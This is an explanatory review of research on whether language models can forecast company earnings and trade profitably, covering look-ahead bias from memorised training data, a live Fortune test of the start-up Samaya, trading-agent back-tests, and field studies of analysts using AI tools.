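One year is a short test, and waiting for more data lengthens it only for the old model. Companies report once a quarter, so by December 2026 a model with a cutoff at the end of 2025 can be tested on results from at most three later quarters, and its successor's training data will probably cover all of them. This is partly why so much of the careful evidence concerns models that few professionals would now choose. *研究员要失业了？*, an article by 杨 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that OpenAI's September 2026 tool for investment bankers and stock analysts runs on GPT-6 Astra.

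The training cutoff can also be unclear, because developers may keep training a model on newer material after collecting the main body of text. A live test avoids this problem because the model makes its forecasts before the results are known. *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* (Roberts, 2026) reports a live test in which an AI start-up's forecasts beat Wall Street's estimates 40 times out of 50.

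### Hiding the company's name

Anonymising the data lets researchers use decades of results, but whether it works depends on how many clues are left. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that models could still recall outcomes when names were hidden, while Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4 couldn't make informed guesses about which company or year a set of standardised accounts came from. A table of numbers in a fixed format contains far fewer clues than a press release, which may mention a product, a merger or a chief executive.

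A failed guess is good evidence that the model did not already know the answer, but it leaves some doubt. The model might associate a pattern in the accounts with a particular period, and lean towards the right answer, without being able to name the company. Kim and colleagues therefore also looked at crises. A model with some memory of the financial crisis or the pandemic should have done unusually well in those years, because it would have known that most companies were about to suffer, but GPT-4 did not.

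They also argue that GPT-4's accuracy came from its analysis of the accounts. A network that saw only GPT-4's written analysis, without the accounts, predicted the direction correctly 59% of the time. This is weaker evidence against memory than it seems, because a model that remembers an outcome can write a plausible argument for it, and that text will then predict the outcome well.

Anonymising can also make a model look worse than it is. Human analysts know which company they are studying, and much of what they know about it is legitimate information from before the forecast. A model that cannot use such knowledge in the test may do better in practice.

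### Measuring how much a model remembers

Gao and colleagues leave the forecasts as they are and test whether memory improved them. They used the Kodak question on a large scale. For each company and date, they asked the model whether the share price rose or fell on the next trading day, and allowed three answers: up, down or unknown. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so they could read off the probability of each answer. Their measure of memory is

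memory = probability of "up" + probability of "down"

A value near 1 means the model commits to a direction, and a value near 0 means it answers "unknown". The question contains no news, so any commitment must come from the training data. The average was clearly above zero for the years before Llama 3.3's cutoff in December 2023, and it fell almost to zero the year after.

The researchers then checked whether the model's forecasts were better where its memory was stronger. They fitted an equation of this form:

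actual return = a + b × forecast + c × memory + d × (forecast × memory)

Here b measures how well the forecast predicts when the model remembers nothing, and d measures how much better it predicts as the model remembers more. If d is above zero, the forecasts probably rely partly on memory.

They found leaks in both tasks. In the first, the model read a headline and forecast the next day's share price. A one-step improvement in its forecast, such as from neutral to positive, went with a return 0.21 percentage points higher. When memory was one standard deviation stronger, that difference grew by 0.067 points, or about a third. In the second task, the model read transcripts of earnings calls, where managers discuss results with analysts, and forecast investment spending two quarters ahead. The same increase in memory strengthened the link between forecast and actual spending by about 12%.

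The model's answers to the memory question predicted returns even when it was given no headline, but only where its memory was strong. This is hard to explain except by recall.

The pattern in the equation has another possible explanation. A model is more likely to remember days with dramatic news, and headlines may predict returns better on those days. Gao and colleagues respond that the pattern disappeared in 2024, after the cutoff. But the memory measure was close to zero for almost every case in 2024, which left little variation for estimating the pattern. Its disappearance therefore supports their reading less than it might seem to.

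The test also has limits by design. It shows that forecasts are contaminated but doesn't correct them, and it covers only direction. It requires access to the model's probabilities, which developers don't always provide. And a model trained to say "unknown" when in doubt might pass even though its memory still influences its forecasts.

Another approach is membership inference, which tries to determine whether a text was in the training data, for example from how well the model predicts it. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) applies this to financial forecasts and reports its limits as a filter for contaminated ones. It also describes earlier work, FINSABER, in which much of the excess return of language-model trading strategies disappeared after controls for look-ahead bias and for survivorship bias, the error of testing only on companies that still exist.

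### Models that have read only old text

A researcher can also train a language model from scratch on text published before a given date. A model trained only on text from 1999 or earlier can't have learned how the internet bubble ended. Gao and colleagues mention such a model by Kelly and co-authors, which has 4 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in date order.

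Training a model only on text published before a cutoff date comes closest to removing look-ahead bias from long back-tests, provided that the dates are right. Web pages often change after their publication date, and a few updated articles could let later facts in. The larger drawback is the cost of training, which keeps these models small. Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters, more than 17 times as many as one such model, and the leading commercial models are probably much larger still. A poor forecast by a small model may only reflect its size, and a bank can't judge from a good one how far to trust the commercial model that its analysts use.

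### Results for newer models

GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite are well behind the models of late 2026. Newer models should reason better about financial accounts, but their training data also includes more recent news, and they may have memorized more of it. A better back-test score is therefore not clear evidence of better forecasting.

*AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) describes an experiment that tested 2026 models with these problems in mind. A team from Tsinghua University had several models trade Chinese shares from the start of 2024 to April 2026. The team removed identifying information from the shares and controlled for the models' training periods. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 85.3%, while the main index, the CSI 300, gained 36.9%. Kimi, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, lost 24.2%.

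If the controls worked, memory doesn't explain Qwen's success, but luck might. Each model managed one portfolio through one stretch of market history, and with several models trading, one is likely to do very well by chance. The experiment also measured trading, which requires a model to be right about something the share price doesn't already reflect. A model could forecast earnings well and still make no money if other investors expected the same results.

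*From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) is broader than the earlier tests of direction. It checks models' conclusions from companies' official filings against reported earnings per share, the range of analysts' forecasts and the share price's reaction. Using all three could help distinguish a model that forecasts the business well from one that only guesses market sentiment.

### Can a model tell when it is guessing?

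An investor could cope with an unreliable model if it flagged its uncertain answers. Kim and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate its confidence in each answer from 0, a random guess, to 1. Forecasts with higher ratings were more accurate.

In Li and co-authors' test, GPT-4's accuracy fell after the knowledge cutoff, but its confidence did not. Confidence can still separate better forecasts from worse ones after such a drop. For example, a model might be right 75% of the time when it reports high confidence and 60% when it reports low confidence before the cutoff, and these figures might drop to 60% and 50% afterward. High-confidence forecasts would still be the better ones, but they would be right less often than before, and a user couldn't see the change in the model's answers. A user who learned to trust the model on past data would then rely on it too much.

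When Gao and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 what it remembered, its answers did change sharply at its cutoff, where it began answering "unknown". Asking a model what it recalls about a date may therefore be more informative than asking how sure it is of a forecast. But the two results come from different models and tasks, so it would be worth asking one model both questions.

### The same text, a different answer

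A language model can give different answers to the same question because it usually picks each word at random, with more probable words picked more often. Kim and colleagues set this randomness to its minimum. People who use a chatbot at work usually can't do this, and many don't know how much the answer would change if they asked again.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, measured this and then looked at a larger source of change. Financial documents are long, so many AI systems have one model summarise them and pass the summary to another, which makes the decision. The researchers took 300 quarterly reports and 297 earnings-call transcripts from the hundred companies in the S&P 100 index, all from 2025. They used only the part of each report in which managers discuss the results. GPT-5.4-mini cut each text to about 4% or 5% of its length. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite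 and Claude Haiku 4.5 then each judged whether the outlook was bearish, neutral or bullish, which roughly corresponds to advice to sell, hold or buy. They judged the full text and the summary separately, three times each, and the researchers averaged the three readings. The table shows how often the judgment differed from the original judgment on the full text:

| What the model read the second time | Quarterly reports | Earnings calls |
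|---|---|---|
| The same full text | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| An ordinary summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| A summary that had to keep caveats and comparisons | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| The better of two such summaries, after a check against the source | 19.5% | 19.9% |

The first row shows the effect of chance alone. It is smaller than most users will see, because averaging three readings reduces the randomness. Two single readings of the same text disagreed about 10% of the time. Models also differed. *Flippin’ heck* (Klement, 2026) reports about 11% for Gemini on the quarterly reports, which implies about 3% for Claude.

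The effect of the summaries is several times larger. Lee and colleagues sorted the statements in each document into headline facts, context and routine text. Context made up 25% of the statements in the quarterly reports but only 9% in the summaries. A summary might keep "revenue rose 12%" but drop the next sentence, which explains that most of the rise came from a contract that has since ended. Every statement in the summary would be true, but the outlook would seem better than it is. When the researchers restored the missing context to summaries that had changed the judgment, 37% of the judgments on quarterly reports returned to the original. Restoring the same number of other facts reversed only 16% to 19%.

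Asking for the caveats helped about as much as the more elaborate method in the last row, which did slightly better, but by too little to distinguish from chance. In a smaller check, lengthening the summary from 20 points to 40 did not solve the problem, as judgments still changed much more often than they did on rereading.

A changed judgment may still be right, because it is compared with the model's own reading of the full text, which may have been mistaken. The best evidence that the changes do harm comes from a commercial forecasting product. The researchers measured how closely its forecasts matched the next quarter's share returns. The reported percentages imply that ordinary summaries weakened the match by about an eighth compared with the full documents. The checked summaries improved it by 8.3%. The paper gives only relative changes, so it is hard to know how good the forecasts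 were to begin with.

Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023) had earlier reported a more favourable result in *Bloated Disclosures*, that ChatGPT's summaries of company documents explained share price reactions better than the documents did. They withdrew the paper in October 2025 after a co-author tried to replicate key results and could not. The withdrawal notice doesn't mention their separate paper testing earnings forecasts.

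A model given the full document may still not use what it reads. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) tested whether particular disclosures in companies' annual reports affected a model's recommendation. The disclosures had almost no effect when the model read the whole report or worked from notes on each part, but a targeted extract placed just before the question did have an effect. A model can therefore find a fact when asked about it and still leave it out of its advice.

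*Same Person, Different Advice* (2026), the year's largest check of repeated answers, tested how much of their savings several models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, would advise 800 households to hold in shares. Repeating a prompt exactly moved the recommended percentage by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model. Changing only the household's answer to a question about its attitude to risk moved it by 10.5 to 16.3 points on average. For Claude, rewording the rest of the prompt had little effect on the size of this swing. Some change is right, because a cautious household should hold fewer shares. But people do not always answer such questions the same way twice, and a user who checks a model by repeating the same prompt would see only the smaller variation.

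## Forecasts made before the results were known

In October 2026 Samaya, an AI start-up whose clients include banks and hedge funds, told Fortune magazine that it could forecast company results more accurately than Wall Street's analysts. Jeff John Roberts, an editor there, invited the company to prove it. Fortune and Samaya picked 50 big companies in ten sectors, all due to report third-quarter results between 26 October and 5 November. At least a day before each company reported, Samaya forecast either its earnings per share or its revenue, whichever mattered more for that company. Samaya's system therefore can't have memorized the answers.

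Roberts put the forecasts in a spreadsheet next to the consensus from Bloomberg, a data vendor, and added the actual figures as companies reported. Samaya was closer for 40 of the 50. The table gives four of its wins and one of its losses:

| Company and measure | Samaya | Consensus | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir, revenue | $2.30 billion | $2.18 billion | $2.31 billion |
| Permian Resources, EPS | $0.69 | $0.625 | $0.69 |
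| UPS, adjusted EPS | $1.65 | $1.62 | $1.67 |
| Verizon, revenue | $34.52 billion | $34.77 billion | $34.31 billion |
| Yum Brands, EPS | $1.42 | $1.49 | $1.56 |

Samaya's forecast for Yum Brands was 14 cents too low, and the analysts' was 7 cents too low. Samaya was also less accurate than the analysts on Amazon's and Google's revenue. Amazon reported $201.94 billion, only 0.1% below the $202.20 billion estimate listed by 24/7 Wall St. If Bloomberg's consensus was similar, Samaya had to come within about $260 million of the result to beat it.

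Samaya's chief executive, Maithra Raghu, told Roberts that the analysts typically won on very big companies, which are the subject of a lot of private research. Samaya had trained its system mostly on public material such as filings, news reports and interview transcripts. Raghu's account fits Ham's back-tests, in which the machine's lead was smallest on the largest companies. But the analysts also won on Yum Brands, PayPal and S&P Global, which are much smaller than Amazon and Google. And dozens of analysts follow a company like Amazon, so their average forecast may be hard to beat whatever research they use. Ten losses are too few to show which explanation is right.

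Raghu expects to add analysts' notes to the training data, but worries that this could bias the system by teaching it the analysts' habits. Ham's best models avoided this problem by forecasting the analysts' error. A language model that only reads the notes doesn't forecast that error unless its builders add the step.

### What 40 wins out of 50 proves

If each comparison were a fair coin toss, Samaya would win 40 or more of 50 about once in 80,000 tries. But a coin toss is too weak a benchmark, because most companies beat the consensus. A rule that adds one cent to the consensus EPS, without any analysis of the company, is closer than the consensus whenever the company reports more than half a cent above it. That rule would win almost as often as companies beat the consensus.

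S&P 500 companies beat the consensus forecasts very often that quarter. In FactSet's data, 84% beat the EPS consensus. *S&P 500 Q3 Earnings On Track For +28.9% Growth* (Prior, 2026) gives 82.4% for the 454 companies that had reported by 13 November. Fewer companies beat the revenue consensus. Prior's figure is 75.1%, and EconoTimes' *S&P 500 EPS Beats Outnumber Revenue Beats as Earnings Upside Stays Modest* (2026) gives only 66% for the companies that had reported by 23 October. The shares were similarly high in the previous quarter, at 87% for EPS and 77% for revenue, according to FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026).

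The next table gives the chance that the add-a-little rule would win at least 40 of 50 comparisons, if the cases were independent:

| Share of results above the consensus | Chance of 40 or more wins |
|---|---|
| 50% (a fair coin) | 0.001% |
| 66% (revenue, companies reporting early) | 2% |
| 75% (revenue, nearly all companies) | 26% |
| 84% (EPS) | 83% |

Samaya's 50 forecasts included both EPS and revenue. If they were split evenly, the rule would have had a 25% to 50% chance of doing as well as Samaya.

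That doesn't mean Samaya was using such a rule. It correctly forecast that Verizon's revenue would be below the consensus, which a rule that always adds something can't do. Roberts also writes that most of Samaya's wins were by a considerable margin, and a rule that adds one cent can't win by more than a cent.

A larger adjustment to the consensus could have beaten it by more. S&P 500 companies reported earnings 2.6% above estimates on average that quarter, according to MarketWatch. Adding 2.6% to the consensus would have given $1.66 for UPS, $0.64 for Permian Resources and $1.53 for Yum Brands. All three are closer to the reported earnings than the consensus was, and two are closer than Samaya's forecasts. But nobody knew in October that the average would be 2.6%. It was unusually low, and MarketWatch's *Corporate America's profit numbers are just barely beating Wall Street's expectations*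 (2026) described a similar figure of 2.7% as the narrowest margin in about four years. Adding the five-year average of 7.5% would have given $1.74 for UPS, which is less accurate than the consensus.

Counting how many of the 50 results in the spreadsheet were above the consensus would mostly settle whether Samaya's 40 wins reflect skill. If 39 were, always predicting a result above the consensus would have done nearly as well as Samaya. If only 27 were, the 40 wins would be hard to explain without skill.

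### Old forecasts and a shared quarter

Samaya's forecasts may also have been more up to date than the analysts'. Suppose 20 analysts cover an oil producer and the oil price jumps. Fifteen of them raise their forecast to $1.05 and five leave theirs at $0.85, so the consensus is $1.00. A program that reads the news the day before the report could forecast $1.05 and beat the consensus with no more information than most of the analysts have. This is plausible for that quarter, when crude prices spiked amid the war in Iran and oil companies reported some of the strongest results. Permian Resources, which Samaya forecast exactly, is an oil and gas producer. By the time it reported, the quarter had been over for weeks and anyone could look up the average oil price. If Bloomberg's consensus contains stale forecasts, as I/B/E/S's does, part of Samaya's lead is over analysts who had not updated theirs.

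The 50 companies also reported within two weeks of one another, after the same three months of economic news. A system that happened to be right about consumer spending or the oil price would have been right about many companies at once. The figure of 1 in 80,000 is correct only if the wins are independent. If the results for any two companies had a correlation of only 0.05, a system with a 50% chance of winning on each company would get 40 or more wins about once in 80 tries.

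Samaya approached Fortune, and a start-up whose forecasts had performed badly in private would probably not have done so. Samaya also had a say in which companies were on the list. Neither fact suggests that the result is false, but both made a favorable result more likely.

### A harder test

A more decisive test would compare the AI with a stronger benchmark, such as the average of forecasts that analysts had updated in the last few days, plus the amount by which similar companies had beaten such averages in the past. An AI with no advantage would beat this benchmark about half the time. With 50 companies, the AI would need 33 wins, or 66%, for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 400 companies, it would need only about 55%. Both thresholds would be somewhat higher if wins came in clusters.

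The test should cover every company in an index, so that nobody chooses the list. Someone other than the AI company should hold the forecasts and set the measure for each one beforehand. The test should score the size of the errors as well as the number of wins. Most importantly, it should run until it includes a quarter in which companies disappoint. Rules that add something to the consensus would then lose most of their cases, while a forecaster with real information should still do well. That could take years, and Samaya will probably have replaced its models by then, so the test would in effect measure the company's service rather than any one model.

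### Why a better forecast may earn nothing

Even if Samaya passed, a fund that bought its forecasts could still lose money, because a share price already reflects what investors expect, and they may expect something quite different from the published consensus. In Ham's data, investors' expectations were much closer to the best machine forecast than to the analysts'. Investors also care about more than last quarter's profit. Walmart beat the earnings forecasts in August 2026, but its shares fell because, Prior writes, tariff refunds had supplied part of the profit and the company's guidance for the next quarter was disappointing.

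In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) tested a simple rule on US shares in 2026. The rule bought a company's shares for one day after a headline reported that the company had beaten estimates or raised its outlook, and bet against them after a miss or a cut. It earned 0.32% per trade when Wang matched headlines to share prices by date, but lost 0.07% when it could trade only after each headline had appeared, starting from the next morning's opening price.

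The difference came from 178 headlines published after the market had closed. A back-test that matches headlines to prices by date pairs a 4:05 p.m. headline with the 4:00 p.m. closing price, so the rule seems to buy before the news. On those headlines it appeared to earn 1.03% per trade, but with correct timing it lost 0.08%. This is another form of look-ahead bias, unrelated to what a language model remembers. The apparent gain is also a rough measure of what advance knowledge is worth. Most of the price change happens overnight, so the gain goes to people who already held the shares. An accurate forecast made the day before could in principle capture it, if other investors did not expect the same thing.

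### Beta and alpha

A trading profit can come from skill or from owning shares while the whole market rises. Finance separates the two with a pair of Greek letters. Beta measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the market, so a portfolio with a beta of 0.5 tends to gain 5% when the market gains 10%. Alpha is what remains after subtracting the return that beta explains, and usually also the return from leaning towards a style, meaning a group of shares that tend to move together, such as recent winners. In simplified form:

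return above cash = alpha + beta × (market return above cash) + return from styles

If the market gains 20% above cash and a fund with a beta of 1.1 and no style exposure gains 24% above cash, then 22 points come from the market and 2 are alpha. Anyone can buy the market's return cheaply through an index fund, so alpha is the part worth paying a manager for.

### Trading agents on US shares (reconstructed)

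Wang's main experiment back-tested trading agents built on six small and mid-sized language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Llama 3.2. It covered the rising US market of 2026, the falling one of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. Each agent started with $100,000 and could trade the shares of 56 large companies once every five trading days, holding at most ten at a time. It received price trends, the state of the market and recent headlines, with each headline available only after the minute it was published. Wang ran each period with the companies' real names and again with the names and dates disguised.

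Wang found no alpha distinguishable from zero in any of the 91 agent runs. A single run is weak evidence, because a year of daily returns is so noisy that only an alpha of about 14% a year or more would be detectable. The average alpha across all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a margin of error that extends just above zero. Exposure to the market and to investment styles made up 78% of the return in the typical run.

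Wang also tested the individual decisions. For each purchase or sale, Wang replaced the share with a random one from the same industry on the same day, 1,000 times over, and checked where the agent's real choices ranked. The agents' average run ranked at the 54th percentile, compared with the 50th expected from luck alone.

All five models that traded regularly tended to buy the shares with the most positive headlines, but those headlines had almost no relation to returns over the following week. In further runs with two of the models, Wang removed the headlines or gave each company another company's headlines, and the agents earned about as much as before. The agents also timed the 2020 crash badly, with 69% of their money in shares at the peak in February, 14% at the low in March and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery. A mechanical rule that follows price trends earned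 67.4% that year, far more than any of the models.

Two runs of the same model in the same period, differing only in the random numbers used, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. A ranking based on one run per model, as in many demonstrations, therefore mostly reflects luck.

None of the six was among the strongest models available when Wang ran the tests, so a better model might do better. But remembering past share movements should have helped these models. Asked without any data how shares had moved in 2022, GPT-5.6 Luna got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always giving the more common answer. Yet even the runs with real company names produced no significant alpha.

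### Trading agents on Chinese shares (reconstructed)

In the Tsinghua University experiment with anonymised Chinese shares, Qwen 3.6 Plus did far better than the market index. To check whether the companies could be recognised, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, asked ten stronger models to identify them from the anonymised data. The best model's first guess was right only 3% of the time.

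Five of the ten agents beat the market index. The researchers then split each agent's return into the parts that came from the market, from styles and from picking shares. Four of the results, in percentage points:

| Model | Market | Styles | Picking shares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 41.8 | 29.2 | −0.7 | 70.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.0 | 16.6 | 0.2 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0 | 11.8 | −14.9 | 36.9 |
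| Kimi K2.6 | 32.1 | 22.0 | −77.8 | −23.7 |

Qwen's success came almost entirely from holding shares in a rising market and favouring investment styles that did well. On average the agents favoured volatile shares that had recently moved a lot, which would matter if many investors used them at once. Claude was the only one of the ten agents that did not lose money by picking shares, and its gain was close to zero. The four agents that lost most by picking shares also traded most.

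The totals in the breakdown are lower than some of the headline returns, partly because the headline figures are the median of several runs and the breakdown is an average. GPT-5.5 had a median return of 61.3% and an average of 36.9%, which suggests that its runs differed a lot. Several of the researchers work for StepFun, a Chinese AI company whose own model was in the test. That model trailed the index, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

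A bigger limitation is that these agents saw only share prices and trading volumes, not company accounts or news. The experiment therefore tests whether language models can find patterns in prices, a task that simpler machine-learning models have done for years. One of the models the researchers trained for comparison returned 86.6%, slightly more than Qwen's headline 85.3%.

Wang's agents had headlines but no full accounts either. Neither experiment asked an agent to forecast a company's earnings, compare the forecast with what investors expected and trade on the difference. Van Binsbergen and colleagues' strategy came closer to that, but its profit disappeared after Zhang and colleagues' correction. So the trading results don't contradict Samaya's results, and they give no reason to think its forecasts would make money.

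### Trading with real money

Banks are also testing AI on past data. JPMorgan built AI agents that beat a portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds, a common benchmark for investors. Toulon's *Portfolio managers are safe from AI. Analysts are not* links to a Bloomberg report whose web address shows that they did so in back-tests. Without knowing how much risk the agents took and how many versions the bank tried, outsiders can't tell whether the result reflects skill.

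Several research projects let models trade as events unfold, but these tests can't be repeated. Wang points out that no later model can trade live during the 50 days that one of them, LiveTradeBench, covered. An audited record of a fund run by AI would be better evidence, because the fund would have traded at real prices and paid real costs. Investors would still have to separate alpha from beta, find out how often people had overruled the AI, and count the AI funds that had closed after losing money.

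If a fund's returns were as noisy as those of Wang's agents and its true alpha were 3% a year, which would please many investors, it would take about 23 years of trading to tell that alpha from luck. By contrast, a forecaster that covers 400 companies makes 1,600 quarterly forecasts that can be checked after one year.

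## What changed when analysts and investors were given AI tools

The tests so far compared machines with people or let machines trade alone. At work, a person usually reads what the machine produces and then decides, so a good tool can still lead to worse decisions. The evidence on this comes from field data, which are records of real decisions by analysts and investors. The researchers don't control who uses the tool.

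### FactSet's Mercury

On 14 December 2023 the data vendor FactSet launched Mercury, a tool built on language models. It answers plain-English questions from FactSet's own databases, draws charts and helps put together presentations. Existing subscribers paid nothing extra. Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026) treated the launch as a natural experiment in *Generative AI for Analysts*. They collected sell-side reports on US companies from January 2022 to October 2024 that included a revised earnings forecast. Counting each company in a report separately gave 46,853 cases from 413 analyst teams at 21 brokers.

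Analysts name their data sources in the text and under charts and tables, so the researchers could see which reports cited FactSet. They compared those reports with the others using difference-in-differences. They controlled for lasting differences between analysts, anything that affected all reports on a given day, and anything particular to a company or a broker in a given year. They used GPT-4o-mini, a language model, to count the separate sources, topics and analytical methods in each report. Two assistants checked a sample and found error rates of about 3% for sources, 11% for topics and 9% for methods.

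After the launch, reports that cited FactSet drew on 26% more sources, covered 24% more topics and used 21% more methods, relative to reports that did not. Charts increased more than text or tables. Analysts also became 3.3 percentage points more likely to publish within three days of a company's results, against an average of 29%.

The forecasts in them became relatively less accurate. The study scores each forecast against those of other analysts covering the same company over the previous 90 days:

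score = (other analysts' median error − this analyst's error) ÷ spread of the analysts' errors

The spread is the standard deviation. If the median error is 6 cents a share, the spread is 5 cents and an analyst misses by 4 cents, the score is 0.4. After the launch, the score of FactSet-citing reports fell by 0.157 relative to other reports, which in this example means missing by about 0.8 cents more. The average score in the whole sample was 0.435, which is positive partly because a new forecast has an advantage over forecasts that may be three months old. So the FactSet forecasts probably still beat the older ones, but by less than before.

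Because the score is relative, it doesn't show whether analysts as a whole got better or worse. The result would look the same if ChatGPT had made every analyst more accurate, with slightly smaller gains for those who cited FactSet.

Investors also reacted less. Unusual trading in a company's shares around the time of a report was lower by 21% of its average.

Investment professionals can easily miss the unfavourable half of these findings. Klement (2026), in *The upside of AI for investment analysis*, described the richer and quicker reports and concluded that "AI improves investment analysis", without mentioning the fall in accuracy. One reader objected that counts of sources and topics measure effort, and asked whether the same analysts' forecasts had become more accurate. The study Klement described includes a similar test, which found that accuracy had not improved.

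### Too much to read

Xue and colleagues' explanation is that Mercury made information easier to find but no easier to absorb. The average report citing FactSet used 19 sources before the launch and 24 after it, according to the paper. An analyst with eight hours for a report could spend about 25 minutes on each of 19 sources but only 20 on each of 24. If Mercury saves enough time on searching and drawing charts, the analyst benefits overall. An analyst who is already short of time may skim the extra material or not read it at all.

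If this is right, the loss of accuracy should be larger for busier analysts. The researchers split the sample in three ways and estimated the change in the score for each half:

| How they measured workload | Heavier load | Lighter load |
|---|---|---|
| Companies the analyst follows (many or few) | −0.174 | +0.044 |
| Size of the analyst's team (small or large) | −0.191 | −0.020 |
| Companies with revised forecasts that day (several or one) | −0.205 | −0.066 |

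All three losses under heavier loads are statistically significant, and none of the changes under lighter loads is. The differences between heavier and lighter loads are less certain. If workload made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the expected direction about 3% of the time for the number of companies, 7% for team size and 9% for busy days. The three splits agree, which adds some support, but they overlap, since an analyst who follows many companies will have more busy days.

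The researchers then tested whether the information itself had got worse. They trained a random forest to forecast earnings from the signals in each report, the company's accounts and the recent consensus, using 70% of the company-years for training and the rest for testing. They repeated this 100 times with different random splits. The forest's typical error was $1.85 a share, against $2.14 for the analysts. In these tests the analysts' score for FactSet-citing reports fell by 0.100 after the launch, while the forest's score did not change significantly, and did not fall for the busy analysts either. Limited attention doesn't affect a random forest, so if its forecasts hold up on the same inputs and people's do not, the problem is probably how people process the information.

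That argument has a gap, because the forest also receives the consensus forecast and the company's past earnings, and it can forecast well from those while making little use of the report. In van Binsbergen and colleagues' forest, the analysts' forecast was the most important input. A forest that made no use of the reports would forecast equally well whether they had improved or worsened. The forest was also trained on some company-years later than the ones it forecast, which the researchers acknowledge as a possible source of look-ahead bias.

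The researchers also tested the quality of the information more directly, by checking whether the share of good and bad news in a report still predicted the direction of the next year's earnings. They found no decline in predictive value after the launch, which counts against the idea that Mercury filled reports with invented facts. But the estimate is imprecise and doesn't rule out a drop of about half in the predictive value of good news.

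Xue and colleagues also found that FactSet-citing reports contained more conflicting signals after the launch, and that reports with more conflict had less accurate forecasts. Both links are statistically significant, but together they explain very little. Conflict rose by 0.016 on the study's scale, and each full point goes with a loss of 0.256 in the accuracy score. The product is about 0.004, less than 3% of the 0.157 to be explained.

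The evidence for the attention explanation therefore comes mostly from the comparisons by workload. That explanation also doesn't specify what the busy analysts did wrong. They may have read everything and still failed to reach a sensible conclusion, or they may have pasted in charts and summaries they had hardly looked at. The researchers looked for signs of haste and found that the loss was no larger in reports published soon after results. But a report can come out late and still contain material that nobody checked. A tool that ranks its findings would help analysts who read everything but couldn't reach a sensible conclusion, while stricter review before publication would help catch unchecked material.

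### Citing FactSet is not the same as using Mercury

The study's main weakness is that its data don't show which analysts used AI. An analyst who took one share-price chart from FactSet counts as exposed to AI even if they never opened Mercury, while one who cited Bloomberg counts as unexposed even if they drafted the whole report with ChatGPT. The researchers acknowledge this and argue that such errors make the two groups more alike, so the true effects are probably larger than their estimates.

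That holds if the mix-ups are random, but analysts choose their sources. FactSet appeared in about a quarter of reports before the launch and about half by the end of 2024, while citations of Refinitiv, another vendor, fell quickly. So the FactSet-citing reports of 2024 include many that would have cited someone else in 2022. If analysts increasingly turned to FactSet for long, complicated reports, those reports would look richer even if nobody had used AI. The accuracy result is less exposed to this problem because the score compares analysts of the same company. That accounts for companies that are hard to forecast, but not for analysts who lean on FactSet to catch up on a company after months of neglect.

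Two details in the paper add to the doubt. The increase in text sources was slightly larger in the first quarter of 2024 than in the second or third, although professionals usually adopt new software gradually. And by the end of its 2024 financial year, FactSet's preview programme for AI products had just over 50 clients across banks, investors and wealth managers. Other subscribers may have used Mercury outside the programme, but so few clients would not suggest that it helped produce half of all reports.

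Other checks support the researchers. Reports that cited Bloomberg, Refinitiv or Capital IQ showed no similar change after December 2023, so a general improvement in data vendors' products is an unlikely cause. Software that detects AI-written text flagged more of the FactSet-citing reports after the launch. The results also held when the researchers classified whole analysts or whole brokers, rather than single reports, as FactSet users. The checks make it likely that something changed in how these analysts worked, and that AI was part of it, but they can't show how much of the change came from Mercury. Researchers could largely work that out from FactSet's logs of who asked Mercury what, and when.

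### A month without ChatGPT

In Italy the experiment ran the other way, and analysts lost a tool. On 30 March 2023 the country's data protection authority found that OpenAI was collecting and processing personal data illegally. ChatGPT was unavailable there from 31 March until 28 April, when OpenAI met the authority's demands, according to *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (2024).

In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues compared analysts based in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. Both groups had the same accounts and news, but only the analysts in Italy lost access to ChatGPT.

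The researchers ran the analysts' reports through software that detects AI-written text. Signs of AI use fell among the Italian analysts during the ban, which is evidence that they had been using ChatGPT and that at least some of them stopped. They also issued fewer earnings forecasts than the foreign analysts. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, a working-paper version of the study by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, found that bid-ask spreads widened too, especially for companies with few analysts or few institutional investors. The spread is the gap between the prices at which traders will buy and sell a share, and it tends to widen when they are less sure what the share is worth.

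In the Italian study, analysts who had used ChatGPT before the ban also made less accurate earnings forecasts during it, according to Christ, Kim and Yip (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in the equity research industry*.

This design has an advantage over the FactSet study because no analyst chose to be banned. Its main limitation is that the ban lasted only four weeks, which included Easter and an Italian public holiday on 25 April. Holidays could explain part of the drop in the number of forecasts, but they could hardly explain the drop in AI-written text. Analysts who publish fewer forecasts may cover different companies, so the accuracy figures may compare two slightly different sets of companies. Some people probably got around the ban by disguising their location, which would make the measured effect smaller than the true effect.

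### Can both be right?

The Italian study implies that AI made analysts more accurate, while the FactSet study found that it made them less accurate. Xue and colleagues explain the difference by what each tool did. ChatGPT in early 2023 mostly shortened routine work such as summarising and drafting, which left analysts more time to think, whereas Mercury supplied additional data that took time to consider. If analysts are short of attention, the first kind of tool should help them, and the second should hurt those with no attention to spare.

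This is plausible, but the contrast between the tools isn't clear-cut. Mercury also automates charts and slides, and anyone can ask ChatGPT for more topics to cover. Neither study observed how analysts used their tool.

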